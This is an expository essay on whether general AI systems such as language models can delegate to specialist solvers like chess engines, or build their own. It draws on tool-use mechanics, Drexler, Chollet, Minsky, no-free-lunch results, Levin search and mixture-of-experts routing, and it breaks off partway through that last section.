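# Can a general AI system rely on specialist solvers, and can it build its own?

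## Four things a general system can do with specialist solvers

A general AI system is one that people use for many kinds of problems, from translation to programming. A specialist solver is a program, network or written procedure for only one class of problems, such as a chess engine. A general system delegates when it passes all or part of a problem to a specialist solver and uses the result. Most general systems today are language models, and they delegate routinely. For example, a model that has to add up a long column of figures will often write a few lines of code and have a computer run them.

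Chess is a good running example because specialist solvers for it have existed for decades and anyone can measure how good a move is. Suppose a user gives a language model a chess position and asks for the best move. The model has several options, which require quite different abilities. It can pick a move itself, call an existing engine and pass on the engine's choice, or write its own engine, run it, and pass on the result.

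### Picking a move without help

A language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to follow a given text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a machine for continuing text. The text is divided into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats. It can use only what training has stored in its weights and what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at each step.

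Standard tokenization suits ordinary prose better than chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) found that it treated the names of squares inconsistently, so they gave their model a separate token for each of the 64 squares and 12 types of piece.

A model that picks its own move has to work out from a line of text where the pieces are, which moves are legal and how the opponent might reply. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models play each other. Each model received the current position and the moves so far, but no tools or list of legal moves. If it proposed an illegal move, it was told only that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts it lost the game.

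A chess engine instead searches through candidate moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and an evaluator scores the position at the end of each line. The engine then plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Kelly (2026) points out in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that traditional engines such as Stockfish evaluate millions of positions per second, while language models rely on pattern recognition to narrow down what they consider.

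Players and programs alike get ratings on the Elo scale. A player rated $R$ who meets an opponent rated $R_{\text{opp}}$ has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%. Ratings are only comparable within one pool of players, which matters here because nearly every study uses a different pool.

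In December 2025, the best model rated against an engine in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reached 758, slightly above the average player on chess.com. The model could ask for a list of legal moves. Ten months later, Bhaskar and colleagues rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 on the scale of another site, Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The two sites' ratings can't be directly subtracted because their scales differ, but the improvement is clearly large. Engines remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, on a list that rates engines against one another.

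### Calling an engine that already exists

A model that calls Stockfish needs to know much less chess. It has to put the position into a format the engine accepts, ask for a move and use the reply. But the model only generates text, so other software has to start the engine.

This software is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as the execution system around a model, which determines what text the model receives, what tools it may call, where files go and when the work stops. A tool is any program outside the model that the model can call and whose output it reads. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, in which the model acts through tools, reads the results and continues. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires this loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and controls such as limits and checks. It also distinguishes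 this kind of harness from an evaluation harness, which runs only after the task is over.

One complete tool call runs as follows, if we fit the sequence in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, to a chess engine. The harness first places a description of the tool in the model's context. The description gives a name, say `best_move`, a sentence about what the tool does, and the form of its input, here a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which packs a whole position into one line. The user asks what Black should play after both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares and White has brought a knight to f3. The model continues the text as it always does, except that it now writes a structured request with the tool's name and this input:

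`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The model then stops. The request also carries an identifier, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says is used later to match results to requests. The harness takes the position out of the request, starts the engine and waits. The engine returns `b8c6`, meaning that the knight on b8 goes to c6. The harness appends this to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which continues from there. It may tell the user to develop the knight, or it may write another request, which repeats the cycle.

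The model never runs anything, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* also stresses. It receives only the engine's description and result, not its code. Delegation therefore takes little effort, but it can fail in a way that has little to do with chess skill. If the model gets one character of the position wrong, the engine may well return an excellent move for a different board.

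A text reply also leaves out most of what the engine has computed. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a language model access to Leela Chess Zero through a tool that typically returns the top moves, each with a probability and a value. In their example, a knight move to c2 has probability 0.34 and value +0.12, and a pawn move to e4 has 0.21 and +0.08. The engine's internal numbers also contain much that this reply omits, including information about king safety and how the pieces work together. To measure the effect of this loss, they trained two versions of the same model, one that received only the text and one that also received 32 vectors computed from the engine's internal state. The text-only version did worse on all six of their tasks, which included commenting on games and imitating human players at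 different levels, and it defaulted to following the engine whatever the task was. That is right for a user who wants the strongest move, but the missing information matters when the answer does not fit into a few characters.

### Writing an engine and calling that

When no chess engine is available, an agent that can edit files and run programs can try to write one. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) describe what this requires. An engine needs a representation of the board, a generator of legal moves (including special cases such as castling and en passant), an evaluation function, and a search procedure. To play other engines, it must also implement the protocol they use to exchange moves. Together, these parts typically take 500 to 5,000 lines of code. The agent has to recall how engines work, turn that knowledge into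 a program, and find its own mistakes.

For the last part it needs a verifier, an automatic check of whether, or how well, a solution works. Chess has unusually good ones. The strictest, called perft, counts the sequences of legal moves of a given length from a given position. From the starting position White has 20 possible moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so the count at depth two is 400. At depth three it is 8,902. Correct counts for greater depths are public, and an engine that mishandles en passant will eventually produce a wrong one. Perft doesn't measure playing strength, so the agent can also have its engine play many games against opponents of known rating and compute an Elo rating. This check is noisier but still requires no human judgment. Many problems, such as writing a legal brief, have no comparable check, so success at building chess engines may not carry over to them.

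The strength of an engine written by an agent has to be tested by experiment, and the strongest that Acher and Jézéquel obtained from agents played at about 2100 Elo, far below Stockfish. On a single position, though, the two engines may play the same move, because many positions have one clearly best move that a modest engine finds as reliably as a great one. If an agent wrote an engine as strong as Stockfish, its moves would be as good in every position. The tool call also looks the same whether the engine is Stockfish or one the agent wrote, since the system sends the same request and receives the same few characters. So we can use the quality of a move to judge the solver that produced it, but we can learn almost nothing from it about where the solver came from.

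Distinguishing a system that can only call existing engines from one that can write its own requires a problem for which no engine exists, such as a newly invented board game. The first system would have to choose moves by itself, while the second might still succeed by writing an engine. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related distinction between intelligence as a process and the particular skills it produces.

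### Two meanings of "expert"

Discussions of delegation often confuse two different things called "experts". Bhaskar and colleagues use "silent experts" to describe chess engines, which are complete solvers that play superbly but explain nothing. Such a solver is separate from the language model and works without it.

In a mixture-of-experts network, by contrast, the experts are sub-networks inside the model. They sit side by side in a layer, and a small learned function, the router, sends each token to a few of them. They are trained with the rest of the model, and none of them can play chess or do anything else useful on its own. The model doesn't send them written requests or get text back, and it can't add a new expert partway through a task. Despite their name, the experts may not specialise in subjects a person would recognise, such as chess or law. Using "expert" only for these sub-networks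 and "specialist solver" for the engine avoids confusion.

One intermediate design is QUEEN, in which Bhaskar and colleagues joined a small language model to the network of Leela Chess Zero through extra layers, so that the language model draws directly on the chess network's internal numbers. I would count the chess network as a specialist solver, since it was already a complete chess player before they attached it to a language model. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. At an early stage of training, when its rating was 1782, they tried replacing the chess network with a written description of the board, and the rating dropped to 514, the same as another model that lost all its games. The rating also fell to 514 when they kept the chess network but skipped the training that taught the language model to interpret it, which shows that access to a solver isn't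 enough if the general system hasn't learned to use it.

### Using, choosing, building, inventing

The chess example contains four abilities, which a little notation from a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, helps to separate. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of tools that an agent has. A tool call is a pair $(d, u)$ of a tool $d$ from that set and an input $u$, and running it in a situation $s$ gives

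$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

where $f$ is the feedback that the agent receives and $s'$ is the situation afterwards.

*Using a solver it is given.* Here $\mathcal{D}$ has one member, and the system must decide whether to call it, write a correct $u$ and interpret $f$. The model with Stockfish attached is an example.

*Choosing the right solver among many.* Here $d$ is also in question. A user who wants the strongest move needs Stockfish, but one who wants a sparring partner may be better off with Maia, an engine that predicts what human players of a given level would do. Choosing between two engines is easy, but Xu and colleagues describe collections of tens of thousands of tools. Their descriptions cannot all fit in the context, so the agent first has to search a catalogue and may never find the right entry.

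*Building a new solver from known methods.* The agent adds a new solver to $\mathcal{D}$, built from existing techniques. For example, a chess engine written this way will use search and evaluation methods that people published long ago.

*Inventing a method.* The agent adds a solver based on a technique nobody has used before. Human researchers came close to this in chess in 2017, when they trained AlphaZero, a neural network, purely by having it play against itself, and it surpassed the strongest engines with handwritten evaluation. Their approach had precursors in other games, and there is no sharp line between a new technique and a new combination of old ones.

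Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others. An agent might call engines flawlessly but be unable to write one, or write a decent engine but pick the wrong tool from a long catalogue. An agent that never builds solvers may be unable to, or may have had no need. Xu and colleagues write the agent's objective as success at the task minus a penalty for cost, and under such an objective an agent seldom has reason to build a chess engine while Stockfish is free to download.

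How far can a general AI system get by relying on specialist solvers that people have already made? Where no solver exists, can the system build one, and invent the method if no known method works?

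## Arguments and theorems about generality by delegation

The idea that a general mind could consist of specialists is much older than language models. Its best-known version is in *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the prologue, which Durusau (2013) excerpts in *The Society of the Mind*, Minsky proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents, but they are far simpler than today's tool-using agents, since each does only one small thing that takes no thought.

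In a section near the end of the book, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky explains why such a collection should be intelligent. "The trick is that there is no trick", he writes. People have many imperfect methods rather than a single powerful one, so when one fails, they can try another that serves the same goal. If that fails too, they can change strategy at a higher level, return to an earlier way of doing things, or approach the problem from a different realm of thought.

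A rough calculation shows how much a variety of methods can help. Suppose that ten methods each solve 30% of problems and fail independently. All ten fail on only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of problems. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because many methods tend to fail on the same hard problems. The person also has to notice that a method has failed before trying the next.

A system with a variety of solvers also has to manage them. Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces a passage in which Minsky credits his colleague Seymour Papert with observing that some crucial steps in children's mental growth come from new "administrative ways to use what one already knows". If the same is true of AI, a system could become more general just by getting better at choosing among its existing specialist solvers.

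### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) develops a detailed version of this idea for AI, called comprehensive AI services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A high-level service such as aircraft design calls on narrower ones, which may call on narrower ones still. The collection as a whole is general, so no component has to be generally intelligent. Drexler was arguing against the common assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent that keeps improving itself.

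Part of the argument rests on how people organise difficult work. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. These fields depend little on one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and merging the daily work would bring little benefit. Drexler thinks this would hold even for minds without human limits on communication. Putting the whole company into one opaque system would only reproduce its departments where nobody could see them.

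This argument has held up only in part. In 2019 Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what generalisation by a single system across all of human knowledge could mean. One language model can now translate, program and discuss organic chemistry. But chess engines play chess far better than language models do, so a broad system still gains by calling a narrow one.

To match requests to services, Drexler suggests representing both as vectors, long lists of numbers that a neural network learns to arrange so that similar things lie close together. If $q$ is the vector for a request and $k$ the vector for a service, a common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

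$$\text{sim}(q, k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction, and it is close to 0 for most random pairs in a high-dimensional space. The system finds the service whose $k$ is closest to $q$ and calls it. This search is practical on a large scale, because one algorithm that Drexler cites can find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds.

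Each service then covers a region in a space of tasks, but some regions have no service. The nearest service to a request in such a gap is unsuitable, so the system also needs a way to detect when none of its services is suitable. Drexler proposes filling the gaps with services that make new services. A metalearning system, which has learned how to learn new tasks, might train a network on demand. AI research and development systems would serve as a backup, covering much wider regions but costing more and taking longer to respond.

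Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he treats that ability as one more service. He does not claim that a fixed set of specialist solvers would be generally intelligent.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that good chess impresses us in a person because it is evidence of a broader ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability that made this possible would have been useful for many other things too. A chess program's play is not evidence of such an ability. The researchers who created the program displayed intelligence in doing so, and crediting the program with that intelligence confuses the process of creating it with the finished product.

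Chollet argues that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks, because developers can raise a system's skill at anything else by building in more knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, relative to the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and the difficulty of the generalisation required. A language model that gains access to Stockfish immediately becomes superb at chess, but on this definition it is no more intelligent than before, because all the engine's knowledge was supplied ready-made.

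Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give similar advice in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recommend judging how general something is by how much it learns, not how much it knows. They compare two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive everywhere else and would be better at designing a street layout for another town. A catalogue of specialist solvers resembles Alice's routes, while a system that can build solvers is more like Beth and may also be slower on problems for which a ready-made solver exists.

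Yudkowsky and Soares also treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, a system for the board game Go, later set records in chess and worked for Atari video games, but they could not have fetched milk from a shop. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no mature formal theory for quantifying such comparisons.

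Drexler partly answers this by distinguishing the ability to learn from the ability to solve problems. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and a scientist intelligent for solving problems. If a neurological defect stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the intelligence in her solutions. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities by training a system and then running it without further learning.

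The example is less decisive than it looks. If the engineer's problems are new to her, she can't solve them from stored answers. She has to work out a method for each one, and she forgets it only afterwards. Similarly, an agent that writes a chess engine and loses the file at the end of the session did acquire the skill, if only for a few hours.

### Why joining specialists may be hard

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a generalist might be hopelessly inferior to specialists in every field. It describes two ways around this and gives a reason to doubt each. One is to network specialists together, but very different kinds of intelligence may not work together. The other is to build a system that is very good at programming specific sub-programs, but a general ability to program may already require the general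 understanding it was supposed to replace.

A small model in the post shows how much depends on the fit. It rates a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and takes its power to be the product of the three, so that a serious weakness anywhere is costly. Suppose that the first three systems in this table take equal effort to build:

| System | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
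|---|---|---|
| Even generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists, joined badly | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| Social and spatial specialists, joined perfectly | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

The specialist beats the generalist even though the formula penalises specialisation. The bad join, which is the post's own example, takes as much effort as two specialists and produces something weaker than either. The last row shows the opposite extreme. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the quality of the connection can matter more than the quality of the parts. The chess model QUEEN is a real example. It lost every game without the training that taught its language model to interpret the chess network.

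Connection also involves more than assigning each task to the right specialist. An encyclopedia entry on *general intelligence* gives the example of bees, which build hives by instinct, and beavers, which build dams by instinct. A human, seeing both, can imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. A dispatcher that sent all hive requests to the bee and all dam requests to the beaver would never produce that combined design.

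In the discussion under the post, a commenter proposed that if any single module comes close to providing general intelligence, it may be a "skill acquisition module". Such a module would have no general intelligence of its own, but it could produce specialised modules for particular domains. The commenter suspected that people have this ability only within limits, since they seem to learn a domain well only if it maps easily onto a way of thinking they already have. An AI system that builds solvers could have similar limits. It might write excellent programs for problems that resemble those in its training data and poor ones for other problems.

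### Where the building happens

If services can make other services, Drexler and Chollet disagree more about which system has general intelligence than about what it requires. Suppose someone invents a board game and asks an AI company's language model for a good move. The model plays badly, so it passes the request to a development service, which writes an engine that the model then calls. Drexler would say that the collection of services as a whole has shown general intelligence, while Chollet would attribute it to the service that wrote the engine, though they could agree on every fact about what happened.

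They could also agree that the answer changes if the development service is a team of human programmers. Drexler wrote in 2019 that automated methods for designing neural networks still needed people to define their search spaces, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. So the AI services of 2019 were generally intelligent, in his sense, only if the human engineers counted as part of them.

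People also depend on tools, so it is hard to fault an AI system just for delegating. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans in metal shells fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale. The obvious reply is that humans designed the shells, which is also why Yudkowsky and Soares use the example.

People rarely design the specialist tools they use. A passenger could not build an aircraft, and a grandmaster who prepares with Stockfish almost certainly did not write it. Minsky lists the methods and ideas that millions of our ancestors developed among the sources of human resourcefulness. The 2014 post likewise describes humans with computers, and humans in organisations, as closer to general intelligence than individuals are. Comparing one AI agent with all of humanity would therefore be unfair. An agent that can't invent a new search algorithm is no worse in this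 respect than the typical programmer, who can't either. Whether one agent can match a capable person with a computer, a library and a few weeks is a separate question from whether AI systems together could replace the whole human process that produces new tools.

Minsky's position is also more flexible than his critics suggest. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he writes that the species evolved many methods and that each person develops more, whereas Chollet presents him as the most prominent advocate of the mind as a collection of relatively static programs. Minsky's theory supports delegation as an account of how a mind works from moment to moment, but it gives little support to the idea that a fixed set of specialists would be enough.

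Using a tool is even harder to distinguish from building one when the tool is a code interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. With a calculator, the input $u$ in a tool call $(d, u)$ might be "17 × 23", and the calculator does nearly all the problem-solving. With an interpreter, $u$ might be 5,000 lines of code that implement a chess engine, in which case the system did nearly all the problem-solving when it wrote $u$. In principle, a single interpreter is enough for every computable task, and there are related theorems about language models with tools. What the system can do then depends on whether it can find the right $u$, rather than on which tools it has.

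### Whether humans are the right standard

Several papers from 2026 reject the assumption, shared by both sides so far, that people are the model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is not good at chess by the standard of ordinary computer programs. Evolution made people excellent at tasks that mattered for survival, such as moving around, and able to adapt only to tasks close to those.

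Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time and memory, and that with realistic amounts people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis and Musk describe what a brain could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can do in practice.

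Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement goal, which is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They want specialists for the finished work, with the slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and they would have engineers coordinate these specialists where necessary. This is close to what Drexler describes.

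Their measure doesn't distinguish learning a skill from obtaining an existing solver. If only speed counts, the fastest way to acquire chess skill is to download Stockfish, which takes a minute and involves no learning. Chollet's definition avoids this problem because it judges skill relative to what a system received ready-made. Without a similar rule about existing solvers, a test of adaptation speed would mostly measure how good a system's internet access is.

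Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single scale of general intelligence. They consider a system generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them, one scoring model might give a system 3.56 and an equally plausible one might give it a completely different score. They add that apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", so it is not obvious why humans should set the standard.

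On this account, a new tool makes a system more generally intelligent if the tool counts as part of it, since the system can now achieve more goals. But the account gives no way to compare the value of, for example, a thousand extra tools with that of the ability to write one's own. It does draw attention to the environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that it would be unfair to put a server with a language model in a desert without power and then call it unintelligent. A system that delegates everything similarly depends on its surroundings, because it loses most of its abilities when the connection to its tools fails.

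Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend entirely on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. Definitions based on acquiring skills did not, and economic definitions gave no clear result. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another reader might classify some cases differently. Still, performance-based definitions usually count a good tool toward a system's generality, while definitions like Chollet's usually don't, and more experiments can't resolve that difference.

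### No free lunch

Three groups of mathematical results bear on what a general system can achieve by selecting or building solvers. The first is the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. People often cite them as proof that general problem solvers are impossible.

The theorems concern search. A method looks for good values of an unknown function $f$ by trying one input after another, without repeating any. There are finitely many inputs and finitely many possible values. Let $d_m$ be the sequence of values the method has seen after $m$ tries. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

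$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function, each with the same weight. Any advantage that one method has on some functions is exactly offset on others.

A small example with three boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box you open first contains a coin in four of them. If it is empty, four arrangements remain, and whichever box you open next contains a coin in two of those. If that is empty too, two arrangements remain, and the last box contains a coin in one. So whatever order you choose, you find your first coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, and on the third in one, and in the remaining arrangement there is no coin to find. No strategy helps, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others.

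Now suppose you know that there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements are left, and both have a coin in the middle box. Even this little structure makes one method better than another, because opening the middle box first always finds a coin, while opening the left box first finds one only half the time.

Nearly all of the functions in the theorem's sum have no structure. For example, there are $2^{1024}$ functions that assign yes or no to each of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, and writing one out as a table takes 1,024 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one in $10^{29}$ of these functions has a description even 100 bits shorter than its table. The rest look like noise, and nobody wants a solver for them. Chess positions, proteins and sentences, by contrast, all follow rules far shorter than a table of every case.

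The 2014 post also dismisses the theorems, but for the slightly different reason that we need an intelligence to perform well only in almost all or most environments, not in all of them. This doesn't quite work because, if every function counts equally, no method reaches any given level of success on more functions than another. The better reply is that the environments we care about are a tiny and very unusual minority.

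Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue for specialisation, and they add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. This added argument assumes that learning one task contributes nothing to another, but learning to program seems to contribute to a great many tasks. They acknowledge elsewhere that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they conflict.

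The theorems can't show that delegation is better than a single general system. A language model, its tools, its way of choosing among them and any solvers it writes together form one method for producing answers, and the theorems apply to that method as a whole. Experiments have to find out which structure real problems share and how well a particular system exploits it.

### Choosing among solvers

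In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice gave a general description of the problem of choosing an algorithm. A problem $x$ comes from some large collection. The selector does not know in advance how each algorithm will do on $x$, but it can compute some features $f(x)$ cheaply. If $p(a, x)$ is the performance of algorithm $a$, the task is to find a rule $S$ that makes

$$p\big(S(f(x)), x\big)$$

as high as possible across the problems that actually occur. For chess, the features might include how many pieces are left and whether the user wants the strongest move or an evenly matched opponent. The router in a mixture-of-experts layer learns a rule of roughly this kind for tokens.

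Two limits follow from Rice's description. If two problems have the same features but need different solvers, the selector will choose the wrong solver for at least one of them. Even with perfect features, a selector can't do better than the best available solver for each problem, so if every solver in the pool fails on a problem, a selector that returns one of their answers fails too.

Sometimes the selector has no useful features and has only the solvers' past performance to go by. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth analysed this case in the late 1980s. Researchers call this setting prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" can be any source of predictions. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm starts by giving each of $N$ solvers a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no question, it adds up the weights of the solvers on each side and picks the answer with the larger total.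 Once the right answer is revealed, it halves the weight of every solver that was wrong.

Suppose there are 16 solvers and nine of them say yes when the answer is no. The algorithm makes a mistake, and the total weight drops from 16 to $7 + 4.5 = 11.5$. Every mistake reduces the total to at most three quarters of what it was, because at least half of the weight was on the wrong side and loses half its value. After $M$ mistakes the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. Meanwhile, the best solver has made $m$ mistakes and still has weight $(1/2)^m$, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

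$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le N\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

If the best of 16 solvers makes 10 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 33, however long the sequence of questions is. Increasing the pool to 10,000 solvers would raise that limit by only about 22, provided the best solver still made 10 mistakes.

These algorithms are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single solver, which is of little use if that solver is bad. If the best of the 16 solvers errs on 1,000 questions out of 2,000, the bound allows 2,419 mistakes, more than there are questions, so it guarantees nothing. A later variant, which picks solvers at random in proportion to their weights, has a tighter guarantee of at most about 1,053 mistakes on average, but that is still no better than tossing a coin.

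Selection can still succeed when the guarantee is empty. Suppose one chess solver judges every endgame correctly and every other position wrongly, and a second does the reverse. On 2,000 positions, half of them endgames, each solver makes 1,000 mistakes. A selector that identifies endgames by counting the pieces on the board makes none. With good features, a selector can get excellent results from two solvers that look useless on their own, provided that at least one of them is right on each problem.

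The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm consults every solver on every question and then learns the correct answer. An agent usually calls one tool and finds out, at best, whether that one worked. Algorithms exist for this harder situation, but with 16 solvers and 2,000 questions, a standard guarantee allows roughly 420 more mistakes than the best solver makes, compared with the 53 allowed by the randomised variant. With 10,000 tools, the allowance exceeds the number of questions, so it guarantees nothing. An agent with a large catalogue therefore can't rely on trial and error and depends heavily on good descriptions of its tools.

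Finally, all the solvers have to answer the same question. When a commenter on the 2014 post suggested combining specialists by weighted majority, another replied that the difficulty lay in combining them across different areas. Someone in Columbus's position has to decide how much time to spend courting royalty for money, inspecting ships and testing the crew. A specialist in each could answer questions about their own part, but making the plan requires weighing the parts against each other. The theorem doesn't establish how well language models do this, so it can only be determined by experiment.

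### Searching for a solver that does not exist yet

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure for building solvers. It finds a solver for any problem whose solutions a program can check, as long as some solver exists. This theorem is surprisingly favourable in one respect, because the procedure needs no knowledge of the problem beyond the checking program.

The procedure runs all possible programs side by side. A program of length $\ell$ bits receives a share of about $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, so short programs get the most and the shares never add up to more than the whole. (This requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another.) Whenever a program produces an answer, the verifier checks it, and the procedure stops at the first one that passes. If some program of length $\ell$ would solve the problem in $t$ steps, including the check, the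 search succeeds within roughly

$$2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

steps, up to a small constant factor.

So a system with no knowledge and hardly any code can build solvers in principle, but it would take impractically long. For a program of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, the running time is multiplied by about $10^{30}$. A machine that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need some 40,000 years even if the program itself needed only one step. The simplest chess engines that Acher and Jézéquel describe take about 500 lines. If one of these could be compressed to 2,000 bytes, the factor would be around $10^{4800}$. This is a good reason to follow Chollet in defining intelligence by efficiency, since almost any system can acquire a skill eventually and systems differ in how long they take.

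Marcus Hutter published a related theorem in 2002, with a much smaller multiplying factor. Given a formal specification of a problem, his algorithm searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably meet the specification and have provable limits on their running time. Alongside this search it runs the fastest program it has found so far. For any program $p$ with such a proof, and a proven time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

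$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the limit itself. The factor of 5 looks excellent next to $2^\ell$. But the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ grow exponentially with the lengths of the program, its time limit and the proof, so the enormous cost has only moved into terms that stop mattering once the inputs are large enough.

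In chess the constant overheads never stop mattering, because the number of possible positions is finite. Hutter's algorithm also requires a proof that a solver meets the problem's specification. One can specify perfect chess as a search through every possible continuation, but Stockfish does not provably play the perfect move, because it relies on shortcuts that usually work. Hutter's algorithm would therefore reject the best chess engine in the world and keep searching for a perfect one. Levin's procedure has a similar problem, since there is no quick way to check that a chess move is the best available. Both procedures require a much stricter standard of success than most useful solvers meet.

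The $2^\ell$ in Levin's result reflects complete ignorance about which programs are likely to work. If a searcher instead generates programs with some other probability $P(p)$, it needs about $1/P(p)$ attempts on average to find a particular program $p$. Random bits produce a given 100-bit program about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A language model that has read the code of many chess engines might produce a working one once in ten attempts, and program search guided by language models depends on this reduction. However, no theorem gives $P(p)$ for a real model. It should be high for programs that resemble published ones, but for a solver that relies on a new technique, it could be anywhere from fairly small to too small for the search to be practical.

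## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts network specialise in

Many of today's largest language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. If each expert handles a subject such as medicine or law, as the name suggests, and a router sends each problem to the right one, then these networks match Minsky's picture and would be strong evidence that a general system can consist of specialists. Anyone can check this by recording which experts the router picks for which text, because several companies and institutes have published the weights of such networks.

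### How the layer works

Most language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel ones, called experts. They usually have the same structure and differ only in their weights.

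Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the usual calculation. For a token with vector $x$, the router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$, which gives one score $h_i$ per expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest weights. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of these experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

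$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

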